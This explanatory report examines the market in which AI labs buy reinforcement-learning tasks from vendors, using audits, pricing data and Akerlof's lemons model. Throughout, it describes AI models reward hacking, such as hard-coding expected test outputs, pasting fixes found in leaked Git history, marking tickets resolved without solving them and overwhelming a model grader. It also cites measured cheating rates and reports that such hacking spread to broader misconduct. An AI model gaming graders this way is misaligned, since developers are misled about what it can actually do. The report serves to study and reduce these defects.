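# Hidden quality in the market for AI training tasks: what labs cannot see and vendors are not paid to fix

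## What does an AI lab buy when it buys a training task?

A training task consists of an instruction to a language model and a grader, which is a program, test suite or second model that scores the first model's attempt. Labs, the companies that develop large AI models, use these tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts each task many times and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for a single model, V3.2 (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*).

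Labs build some tasks themselves and buy many others from vendors, which range from startups with fewer than 20 employees to data companies with billions in revenue. Vendors pay contractors, such as programmers, lawyers and doctors, to write and review the tasks. A model can sometimes get a high score on a task without doing the work, and a task with this flaw looks much like a sound one when the lab receives it.

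### How a model learns from a bug fix

Mechanize, a vendor that specialises in software engineering, compares a task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent. The model works on the task in an environment, which is the software it acts in, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program.

A training task might be to fix a bug in an online shop's code that applies a discount twice when a customer reloads the checkout page. The instruction consists of the complaint and a request for a repair. The environment is a copy of the shop's repository from just before a human developer fixed the bug, with tools for reading and editing files and running programs. The grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour of the code.

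The lab lets the model attempt the task several times, for example eight. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and its step-by-step record is a trajectory. After each rollout the tests run, and the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. In simplified form, a common algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. If two of the eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in the successful trajectories more likely and those in the others less likely. When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, as Barber and Denain explain in an early-2026 article for the research group Epoch AI. The pass rate, the share of rollouts that pass,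 is therefore part of what a lab pays for.

Builders have a standard way to validate a bug-fix task, which Kourabi and Patel describe for SWE-rebench, a public collection drawn from GitHub. A candidate enters the collection only if at least one test fails on the broken code, every failing test passes after the developer's repair, and no test that passed before the repair fails after it. Of some 450,000 code changes, 21,336 passed this and the other filters.

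The shop task can meet all of those conditions and still be hackable, meaning that its grader gives high reward to some attempts that do not solve it. Suppose the tests cover only the one order in the complaint. A model can then add a line that returns the right total for that order and leave the discount bug in place. The task is also hackable if the vendor copied the repository with its full history, including commits (saved changes) from after the bug. The environment then contains the developer's fix, and a model can find it in the later commits and paste it in. A researcher at a young lab described this second trick to Barber and Denain, and *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports leaks through Git logs in two thirds of the environments that Xiaomi released publicly for its MiMo v2.6 model. In a sound version of the shop task, the history stops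 at the bug, and the tests try many orders, reloads and discount codes.

Validation runs the tests on the broken code and on the human repair, but not on what a model might try instead, so it gives the same result for the sound version and the hackable one. The pass rate can also mislead. If one of eight rollouts repairs the bug and three paste the answer, half the rollouts pass, each success counts +0.5, and three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to pasting. On a harder bug that the model cannot fix at all, a shortcut can raise the pass rate from zero, which is useless, to a few percent, which is a range that buyers ask for.

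Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the task's author did not intend, without doing the work. A task has reward integrity when a model can earn high reward only by carrying out the instruction.

### Who knows what

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Nearly all were at the seed stage and had at most three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing also sell tasks. Their advantage is that they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. In July 2026 Mercor moved into software by buying Deeptune, which builds simulated business applications, so that Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders and Deeptune supplies the programs they run in (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

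Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment vendors, often as their first customer, and that OpenAI spends more but uses fewer vendors. They believe that individual research teams do the buying at Google DeepMind.

The contractor is at the far end of the chain. Mercor's *RL Studio (RLS)*, a help page for the company's contractors, describes a writer, who creates and submits a task, and a reviewer, who approves it or sends it back with comments. Contractors may know little about the customer. Mercor's advertisement *Technical Reviewer* offers $80 to $100 an hour for reviewing environments for an unnamed "leading AI lab". According to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, some projects run under code names, and the people working on them do not officially learn who the client is.

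For something like the shop task, knowledge divides roughly as follows.

| Stage | Lab | Vendor | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which skill its model lacks, and how it plans to train | The specification, the price and the abilities of its own people | The instructions and the pay, often not the client |
| Delivery | The instruction, tests and environment, plus the pass rate if it runs its own model | Also who wrote the task, how long it took and what trial rollouts turned up | Where the tests are thin, and whether a chatbot wrote them |
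| Training | Every trajectory and reward, in volumes too large for people to read | Little, unless the lab passes it on | Nothing |
| Release | How the finished model behaves, with thousands of tasks behind it | The public model, and whether the lab orders again | The public model |

A vendor can learn a good deal about a task by testing it before delivery. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in the 2026 Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the company routinely runs ten trial rollouts of the model the customer wants to improve, scores them, and has software and people check that the scores match the goal. But if the model finds a shortcut in only 2% of its rollouts, ten trials will miss it about 82% of the time, and training can then make it common.

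After delivery, the vendor mostly doesn't know how customers use its tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them only to collect model solutions.

Adverse selection is one of two problems that economists distinguish when a seller knows more than a buyer. Good sellers leave the market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones before purchase. A vendor that looks for shortcuts in the shop task has higher costs than one that doesn't. A lab that cannot tell their tasks apart has no reason to pay more for the careful vendor's, so that vendor must either stop looking for shortcuts or leave the market.

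Moral hazard arises after the deal, when the seller saves effort because the buyer cannot observe it. In Foody's example, a task takes ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, or $1,500. If the task sold for $2,000, a price he mentions elsewhere in the talk, the vendor would have $500 left for everything else. Four more hours spent checking the task for shortcuts would cost $600, and the lab would see the same files whether or not the vendor did that work.

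Mercor once made nearly the same argument against its competitors. On a sales page from when its network had about 300,000 experts, Mercor warned that outside vendors can have an incentive to obscure how long the work took and who did it, and offered simple hourly billing as the solution. By the time of Foody's talk, pricing per task had become Mercor's own most common arrangement.

Vendors face the same hazard with their contractors. A researcher who spoke to Barber and Denain wondered how anyone makes sure contractors are not handing the work to a language model.

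### What buyers and sellers told Epoch AI

Much of what outsiders know about this trade comes from the interviews behind Barber and Denain's article. They had input from 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer, smaller labs), nine through calls and nine by text or email. Four more people only checked whether the findings were plausible. Barber and Denain do not explain how they chose the 18 or how many are buyers and how many are sellers. Most of the quotes, all anonymous, come from founders and neolab researchers, so there is little evidence about how the biggest labs buy. The interviews show reasonably well what insiders consider normal, but averages drawn from them would be unreliable.

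Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, and one founder thought $20,000 was possible but rare. Foody later gave a wider range, from $50 to $10,000. Contracts often reach six or seven figures a quarter, and a neolab researcher had seen $300,000 to $500,000. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $500,000 buys 250 to 2,500 tasks. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell to other labs. Vendors can also charge separately for environments, from about $20,000 for a replica of a website to about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

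These prices understate what a bad task costs. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power per task during reinforcement learning. A worthless task bought for $500 would therefore waste nearly five times its price in compute, and the model may also have learned the wrong things from it.

The interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality criterion. "Soundness matters most: high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked," one said. A founder added that checking for hacks takes many iterations. Reward hacking remained the main concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

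Difficulty also mattered. Several people wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A lab researcher complained that tasks lack realism because so many vendors sell buggy, hastily generated copies of websites. A founder said the biggest bottleneck was maintaining quality while raising output, which was harder than finding experts.

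A lab can measure a task's difficulty by running its model on the task and counting passes, but it can't tell from that count whether the task is sound, because the scores themselves may be wrong.

### How much money is involved

Mercor gives the clearest view of scale because reporters obtained its financial documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) put the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. It reported that about 91% came from makers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

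Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The summary gives a gross margin of 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It wrongly presents the 70% as year-on-year growth, but the contractor share looks right. Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, and 周 notes that Mercor disclosed in May that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week, or at least $364 million over half a year.

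Growth has continued since then. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, as Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

Only part of this money buys training tasks, because Mercor also sells evaluations and hires out experts by the hour. The published figures do not separate these products, but they can be used to check Foody's claim that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $100 million, about what all of Mercor's customers together paid in an average month in the first half of 2026. Orders of that size must therefore either be rare or cost less per task.

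Even so, labs spend far more on computing power than on tasks. Barber and Denain compare the more than $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year with the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026.

Contracts between labs and vendors are not public, nor are figures for the share of delivered tasks that labs accept. Labs guard their orders because these can reveal training plans. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach that may have exposed training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor's own system marks tasks as approved or discarded, so the company could calculate how many fail its internal review, but that figure would not show how many the labs reject. The unit of sale is clearer. Foody describes prices per task, and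 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature on China's data companies, describes buyers who pay by the agreed task or project. Neither account explains how far a vendor's pay depends on volume and delivery dates, or who bears the loss when a flaw turns up months after the lab has paid.

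## How often are training tasks defective, and when does it show?

How long a flaw stays hidden depends on its type. A training task built on the online shop's discount bug can be defective in at least four ways, and each affects the scores differently.

| Defect | The shop task with this defect | What the scores look like | What training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable grader | The tests cover only the one order in the complaint | Normal, or better than the model deserves | Hard-coding the total for that order |
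| Impossible task | The file that calculates discounts is missing from the repository | No rollout passes | Nothing, unless the grader is also hackable |
| Grader that rejects correct work | A test calls a helper function by a name that the instruction never mentions | Few or no passes | Guessing or remembering the developer's own code |
| Unreliable software | Orders from one rollout stay in the database during the next | Erratic | Whatever the model did when the database happened to work |

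A lab will notice when no rollout ever passes a task, but the task could be defective or just too hard. A lab gets no such warning of a hackable grader, because rollouts that exploit it pass.

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes three failures from the buyer's side in *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*. In the "stale cache", a model plays a sales agent whose simulated customer database returns old records when it is busy. The model acts sensibly on those records, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct workflow. In the "false resolution", a customer-support environment rewards the model when a ticket's status changes from open to resolved, so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. In the "reward hack", a coding model hard-codes the outputs the tests expect. The first failure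 comes from unreliable software, and the other two come from hackable graders.

Auriel W also lists software faults that are harder to notice. A simulated service may return a default value when a call takes too long, so the model never learns to retry. A reward function may round its scores so coarsely that an excellent action and a mediocre one get the same score. Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, it should be fixed before anyone blames the model.

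### Audits of tasks that models fail

Labs and vendors don't publish the tasks they trade, so outsiders can't count the defects in them. The closest substitutes, though imperfect, are public benchmarks, which have the same parts as training tasks, and a few public training sets. A benchmark should be better than the average purchased task because many users examine it and complain about its mistakes. But many coding benchmarks reuse old GitHub tests that programmers wrote for another purpose, while a vendor can write tests for the task itself.

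SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI built it with unusual care, having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates to choose the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of these 138 tasks had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable model or a person.

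In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instruction never mentioned, which made many valid solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instruction did not specify. One such task was based on a change to a mathematics library that fixed three bugs. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked for all three.

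The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark if all the others are sound. But the 59.4% may be more relevant to a buyer of training tasks, because labs want tasks that their models seldom pass, and models seldom pass a broken task. A lab that keeps only the tasks with low pass rates from a delivery will therefore keep most of the broken ones too.

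Some models passed the broken tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instruction did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes, so a lab that trained on such a task would be rewarding memory.

OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI, a data vendor, released the benchmark, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, so it is probably as close as the public gets to a vendor's product. Within months OpenAI had audited it too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then found 200 broken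 tasks, while a parallel review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) describes an independent audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The auditor reported the problem to the project's repository and got no reply.

In mathematics the grader can compare the model's answer with an answer key, but the key may be wrong. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems take researchers hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the 350 problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Earlier estimates had put the error rate at 7 to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath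 Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* notes that AI helped Epoch find the errors. OpenAI likewise writes that models now make it practical to look for flaws that were once too expensive to find.

Software-generated tasks have a similar problem. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which studies synthetic websites for training agents, checked 720 tasks in 120 environments and compared the results with the generator's verdicts. In unrepaired environments, the generator counted 12.4% of tasks as feasible when they were not. After an automated repair process, the figure was 2.3%.

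### Audits that try to cheat

An auditor who starts from failed attempts will mostly find tests that are too strict, and finding hackable tasks requires someone to try to cheat. OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro looked at failure traces among other things, and agents found tests that let incomplete work through in only 4.1% of the benchmark, while engineers found them in 9.4%.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to earn full marks without doing the work. The models could not read the graders' code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were hackable in this way. A language model identified the hacks, and people audited its verdicts.

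Rajan (2026) used a stricter check in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan showed models the tests and the beginning of the human repair for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then had them write fake repairs. A task counted as hackable only if a fake repair passed the tests but gave different results from the human repair on the same inputs. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same prompt, could hack an average of 57.8% over three runs.

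Some of these differences are harmless, because two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways. Counting only the differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the newer model's rate to 21.8%. If the model never sees the human repair, which is closer to the situation in training, the rate by the broader measure is 32%.

More recent benchmarks vary a lot in how many of their tasks can be hacked. Rajan attacked four released in 2026 and found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in a collection of scientific tasks. Builders can evidently write graders that resist a quick attack, but SWE-bench Pro V2 still had the highest rate of hacks after engineers spent 404 hours on repairs, about half an hour per task, and fixed or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks.

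Models cheat less often when nobody has told them to. Rajan therefore also examined successful attempts in public training data, which had been selected because they passed the tests. Wrong repairs made up 6.9% of 873 attempts in SWE-smith, 5.4% of 485 in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. One wrong repair made an exception for the exact case that the test checked, and another stopped a login service from requiring an encrypted connection. Language models made all of these judgements, and the estimate for SWE-smith ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewing model.

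The measured defect rate depends even more on the definition of "wrong". Rajan judged 12 of 1,344 passing repairs (0.9%) on DeepSWE's public leaderboard to be wrong. TestJack, an auditing method that writes new tests for each passing attempt, rejected 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes it examined. The two audits covered different models and attempts and used different standards of proof, but the gap is wide enough that a lab and a vendor could disagree in good faith about how much of the same delivery is defective.

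### Why shortcuts surface late

Suppose a model finds a shortcut with probability p in each rollout, independently of the others. The chance that n rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model finds a shortcut once in a thousand rollouts (p = 0.001). Before accepting the task, the lab runs 128 trial rollouts, about as many as buyers use to measure the difficulty of a hard task. The chance that the shortcut appears in at least one of them is 12%. The model then attempts the task 320 times in training, for example in ten rounds of 32. If p stayed the same, the chance of the shortcut appearing during training would be only 27%.

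But training raises p by reinforcing the shortcut. If one rollout in a group of eight cheats successfully and the other seven fail, the cheating rollout's reward is 0.875 above the group's average. On an easier task, where four of the others solve the problem honestly, it would be only 0.375 above. Training therefore reinforces rare shortcuts most strongly on hard tasks, which are the ones labs pay for. The model can also learn a shortcut on one task, such as hard-coding outputs, and then use it on the next. Once p reaches 0.01, 320 rollouts have a 96% chance of exposing a flaw that the trial would miss seven times out of eight, but by then the lab has accepted the task.

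Even when a rollout uses the shortcut, the lab may not notice, because the grader records it as a pass and the lab cannot read every trajectory. If people or monitoring software look closely at one rollout in a hundred, they have about a 3% chance of catching the shortcut in those 320 rollouts.

Flaws that many tasks share show up sooner. If a vendor leaves the later Git history in every repository in an order of 500 tasks, ten trial rollouts per task give 5,000 opportunities to find the answer there. With p = 0.001 per rollout, the chance that at least one finds it is 99%. For a gap in the tests of a single task, there are only ten opportunities, and the chance is 1%. Trial runs are therefore fairly good at exposing a vendor's systematic mistakes but poor at exposing carelessness with individual tasks.

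*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a flaw in its grader that the developers discovered only when they used the grader in training. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading and led it to pass bad work. Adding a check on style fixed the problem. The developers were in a good position to find it because they ran both the grader and the training, while a vendor usually sees only the grader.

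Tests that are too strict stay hidden for a different reason, which is that the failures they cause look like a weak model's. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit eighteen months later. It had less reason to check the tasks while scores were rising quickly. It did the audit because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

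### The same task with a different model

The probability p depends as much on the model as on the task, because models differ in how often they try to cheat and in how often their attempts succeed.

Zeng and colleagues tested how often three models could cheat on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. When told to cheat, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Claude Opus 5 in 70%. When the models could also read the grader's code, all three succeeded in more than 80% of attempts.

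The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates cover improper shortcuts in general, not only attempts to fool a grader. For example, one agent freed up space by deleting a file that another team was still using.

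Because of this spread, a vendor's chance of seeing a hack before delivery depends on which model it tests with. If it tries a task ten times with a model that cheats on it in 0.8% of rollouts, it has an 8% chance of seeing a hack. With a model that cheats on the same task in 62.8% of rollouts, it is practically certain to see one. Vendors can test with public models, but the lab will use the task to train an unfinished model, which may be more capable or less restrained.

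A task can also become defective without being changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack more than twice as many of Rajan's 49 tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, even though the tasks were the same. A vendor could truthfully report that no available model had found a shortcut, and a model released six months later could find one.

### What a defective task costs

If a task is impossible but its grader is sound, the buyer loses only the task's price and the computing power spent on it. A task that rewards the wrong behaviour can do more damage. Auriel W describes the buyer's reaction as "you ruined my training run and I have to throw your stuff away."

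Training can tolerate occasional random errors by a grader. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which training leads to the right behaviour as long as the grader passes correct work more often than incorrect work. If a grader accepts 90% of correct repairs and 20% of wrong ones, a correct repair gets 0.7 more reward on average, and with enough rollouts the errors average out. A systematic error doesn't average out, because the model being trained can learn to exploit it. A hard-coded repair that passes every time gets at least as much reward as a genuine one and is often easier to write. According to other work the paper summarises, training can then stall or collapse.

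Few experiments have measured the damage, and their results differ. In one, researchers made half of the training graders too permissive, and the model's true ability fell by 7 points. Rajan mentions another, on a collection of short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points. The results may differ because a model gains little from shortcuts on problems it can easily solve. If so, the larger figure is more relevant to purchased tasks, which are hard by design, but two experiments are not enough to confirm this.

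The damage can also spread beyond the skill the task was supposed to teach, so a flaw in a cheap coding task can affect how the finished model behaves in work unrelated to code. Rajan cites research in which models learned reward hacking in the kind of coding environments labs use for real training, and this led to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. InternetUA reports a similar result from an Anthropic study of August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct.

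Defects are worst in combination. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a benchmark that is not meant for training. If a lab did train on a FrontierMath problem with a wrong answer key, a model that reasoned correctly would always fail, and only one that got around the grader would succeed. Tests for unstated requirements have the same effect, because they reward a model for working out what the grader checks instead of following the instruction.

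The essay also gives a reason to doubt that better graders would be enough. In an experiment it describes, researchers encouraged a model to cheat on Python problems, removed every solution that cheated, and trained a model on the rest. The trained model still cheated far more often than it had before training, possibly because the reasoning behind the honest solutions already leaned towards cheating. If so, a lab that sees its model cheat cannot conclude that the vendor's graders were at fault.

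Even so, faulty tasks do contribute to the problem at the largest labs. In an August 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some faulty training tasks had rewarded workarounds. The company tries to fix such tasks, but wrote that the scale of its training makes it "difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended manner".

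## Do bad tasks drive out good ones?

Adverse selection can shrink or destroy a market, even when buyers and sellers would all gain from trading. The economist George Akerlof showed this with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

### Akerlof's argument

Over time, a car's owner learns whether it is good or defective (a "lemon"). Buyers can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars for sale. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls and buyers offer less, which leads the owners of the next-best cars to keep theirs too.

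In Akerlof's numerical example, this continues until nobody trades. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality p or less want to sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, and a buyer values the average car at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than the price. So no cars sell at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

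*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, uses a version of the model with two levels of quality. Two levels are also enough to show the problem for training tasks. Suppose a robust task, one whose grader resists cheating, is worth $2,000 to the lab after compute costs and costs a vendor $1,200 to make. A hackable task is worth nothing and costs $200 to make. If a share q of the tasks on offer is robust, a lab that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $2,000q per task. Vendors of robust tasks cover their costs only if $2,000q is at least $1,200, which means q must be at least 0.6.

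If only half the tasks are robust, the lab pays at most $1,000 and the vendors of robust tasks leave. Only worthless tasks remain, so the lab stops buying. Each robust task that nobody makes is a loss of $800, the difference between its value and its cost.

A hackable task can also waste the compute the lab spends training on it. If the wasted compute costs W dollars, the average task is worth 2,000q − W(1 − q), and vendors of robust tasks stay only if q is at least (1,200 + W) / (2,000 + W). With W at $2,400, the threshold is about 0.82.

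Bad tasks can drive out good ones even in a market above the threshold, because vendors choose how carefully to work. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 tasks, of which 80% are robust, and pays $1,600 for each. A vendor that supplies 500 of them can save $1,000 by replacing one robust task with a hackable one. This lowers the average value of all 10,000 tasks by 20 cents, which costs the vendor $100 across its own 500. The vendor still gains $900, and every other vendor has the same incentive. Akerlof also argued that when buyers judge by an average, most of the return to good quality goes to the whole group of sellers.

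### How much compute does a bad task waste?

The $2,400 figure comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize's founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025). They estimated it from the price of xAI's model Grok 4, which then sold at $15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text). They reasoned that training costs a lab what it could have earned by selling the same computing power to customers at that price.

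In their experience, one attempt at an advanced task already produced about 100,000 tokens. They projected 500,000 tokens a year later, because Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing fivefold a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, a training run would cost 500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task. They assumed that labs would use each task in five runs, for a total of $2,400 per task.

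The figure was therefore a projection for about August 2026, although Barber and Denain cited it in early 2026 as what labs spend. Erdil and colleagues put the 2025 cost at about $500.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a lower range, from $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. It assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts, which is consistent with Mechanize's 320 (64 attempts in each of five runs). But it puts the cost of a rollout between 10 cents and $1, while Mechanize puts it at $7.50. Mechanize's figure is probably too high for a lab with spare computing power, because it is based on the price of Grok 4, which includes the seller's margin.

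| Compute wasted on a hackable task | Basis | Share of tasks that must be robust |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Compute ignored | 60% |
| $480 | One run at Mechanize's projected cost | 68% |
| $1,000 | Top of Redwood's range | 73% |
| $2,400 | Five runs at Mechanize's projected cost | 82% |

A lab that finds the flaw after one run wastes $480 instead of $2,400, so the market can still work with more bad tasks in it when labs find them early.

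### Did labs come to pay for quality?

Erdil and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from their estimate. A lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a task has little reason to save money by buying a $100 task that teaches the model badly. They predicted that within about a year labs would prefer quality to quantity and spend a few thousand dollars on each task for their flagship models. They also expected labs to shift from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors towards full-time experts.

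Mechanize sells tasks and makes them in this expensive way, so it benefits if labs believe the argument. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers who build environments. That is $150 to $200 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, so a $2,000 task would pay for at most 10 to 13 hours of an engineer's work.

Prices in 2026 only partly support the forecast. Early in the year, Barber and Denain heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, still below "a few thousand". Foody's later range of $50 to $10,000 includes the predicted price but doesn't show what is typical. Expert labour has become expensive in some fields. In October, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour for AI training work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a legal task that took eight hours would cost $3,200.

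Cheap tasks have not disappeared, however. Kourabi and Patel believe labs automate the creation of coding tasks, both by collecting real bug fixes from code repositories and by having a language model insert new bugs. Labs probably pay for expertise where automation fails and use cheap tasks elsewhere, which is less of a change than Mechanize predicted.

Akerlof's problem would remain even if labs were willing to pay more. If a lab that cannot recognise quality raises its price from $1,000 to $2,000, vendors of robust tasks can cover their costs, but the profit on a hackable task also rises, from $800 to $1,800. Mechanize explains why labs want good tasks, but not how labs can tell which vendors sell them.

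### How tasks differ from used cars

Buyers in Akerlof's model judge a car by the market average, but a large lab can judge each vendor by what that vendor has delivered. A few large labs dominate this market. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* describes Anthropic as apparently the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, spending tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025.

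The incentive changes if the lab sets a vendor's price by the average value of that vendor's own 500 tasks. Replacing one robust task with a hackable one then lowers the price of each task by $4, so the vendor loses $2,000 to save $1,000. The prospect of further orders has a similar effect. Both effects depend on the lab being able to measure that average.

Large labs don't always act as a single buyer, though. In a January 2026 newsletter article, *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that many labs leave data budgets to individual researchers, whose preferences differ even between teams. According to the article, some of these researchers don't know the field they are buying for, and vendors can present poor data as good with little outside scrutiny. A vendor that disappoints one team may therefore be able to sell to another. seanzcai offers to evaluate vendors' data,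 and so has an interest in describing quality as a problem.

Akerlof also assumed a fixed stock of cars, but anyone can produce more bad tasks. The blogger andersonbcdefg warns would-be founders that unemployed programmers with AI coding assistants will crowd into the business, and that an environment loses its value once models have learned the skill it teaches. If so, the share of hackable tasks can grow quickly, and vendors that expect to leave the business soon have little to lose if a flaw is found later.

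Trial batches help by giving the lab some information before it pays. Suppose half the tasks on offer are robust, and the lab's trials catch half of the hackable ones without rejecting any robust ones. Of every 100 tasks, 50 robust and 25 hackable ones get through, so 67% of the accepted tasks are robust. That is enough if wasted compute is ignored, but not if each hackable task wastes $2,400 of compute. The trials would then have to catch about 78% of the hackable tasks, which is much easier when a vendor repeats the same mistake in every task.

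A vendor may not know which of its tasks are hackable either, but it knows how much checking it did. If 90% of a careful vendor's tasks are robust and 30% of a careless vendor's are, each vendor knows roughly which kind it is and the lab doesn't, which is enough for adverse selection. Akerlof notes that trade survives if buyers and sellers share the same estimate of each car's quality. This would apply to two vendors that had done the same checks and told the lab about them.

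### Can a vendor prove quality by training on its own tasks?

*RL Environments are Worthless*, an article by the vendor Chakra Labs, lists much the same qualities that buyers ask for, including resistance to hacking. The advice is sensible, but a careless vendor could publish the same list just as easily.

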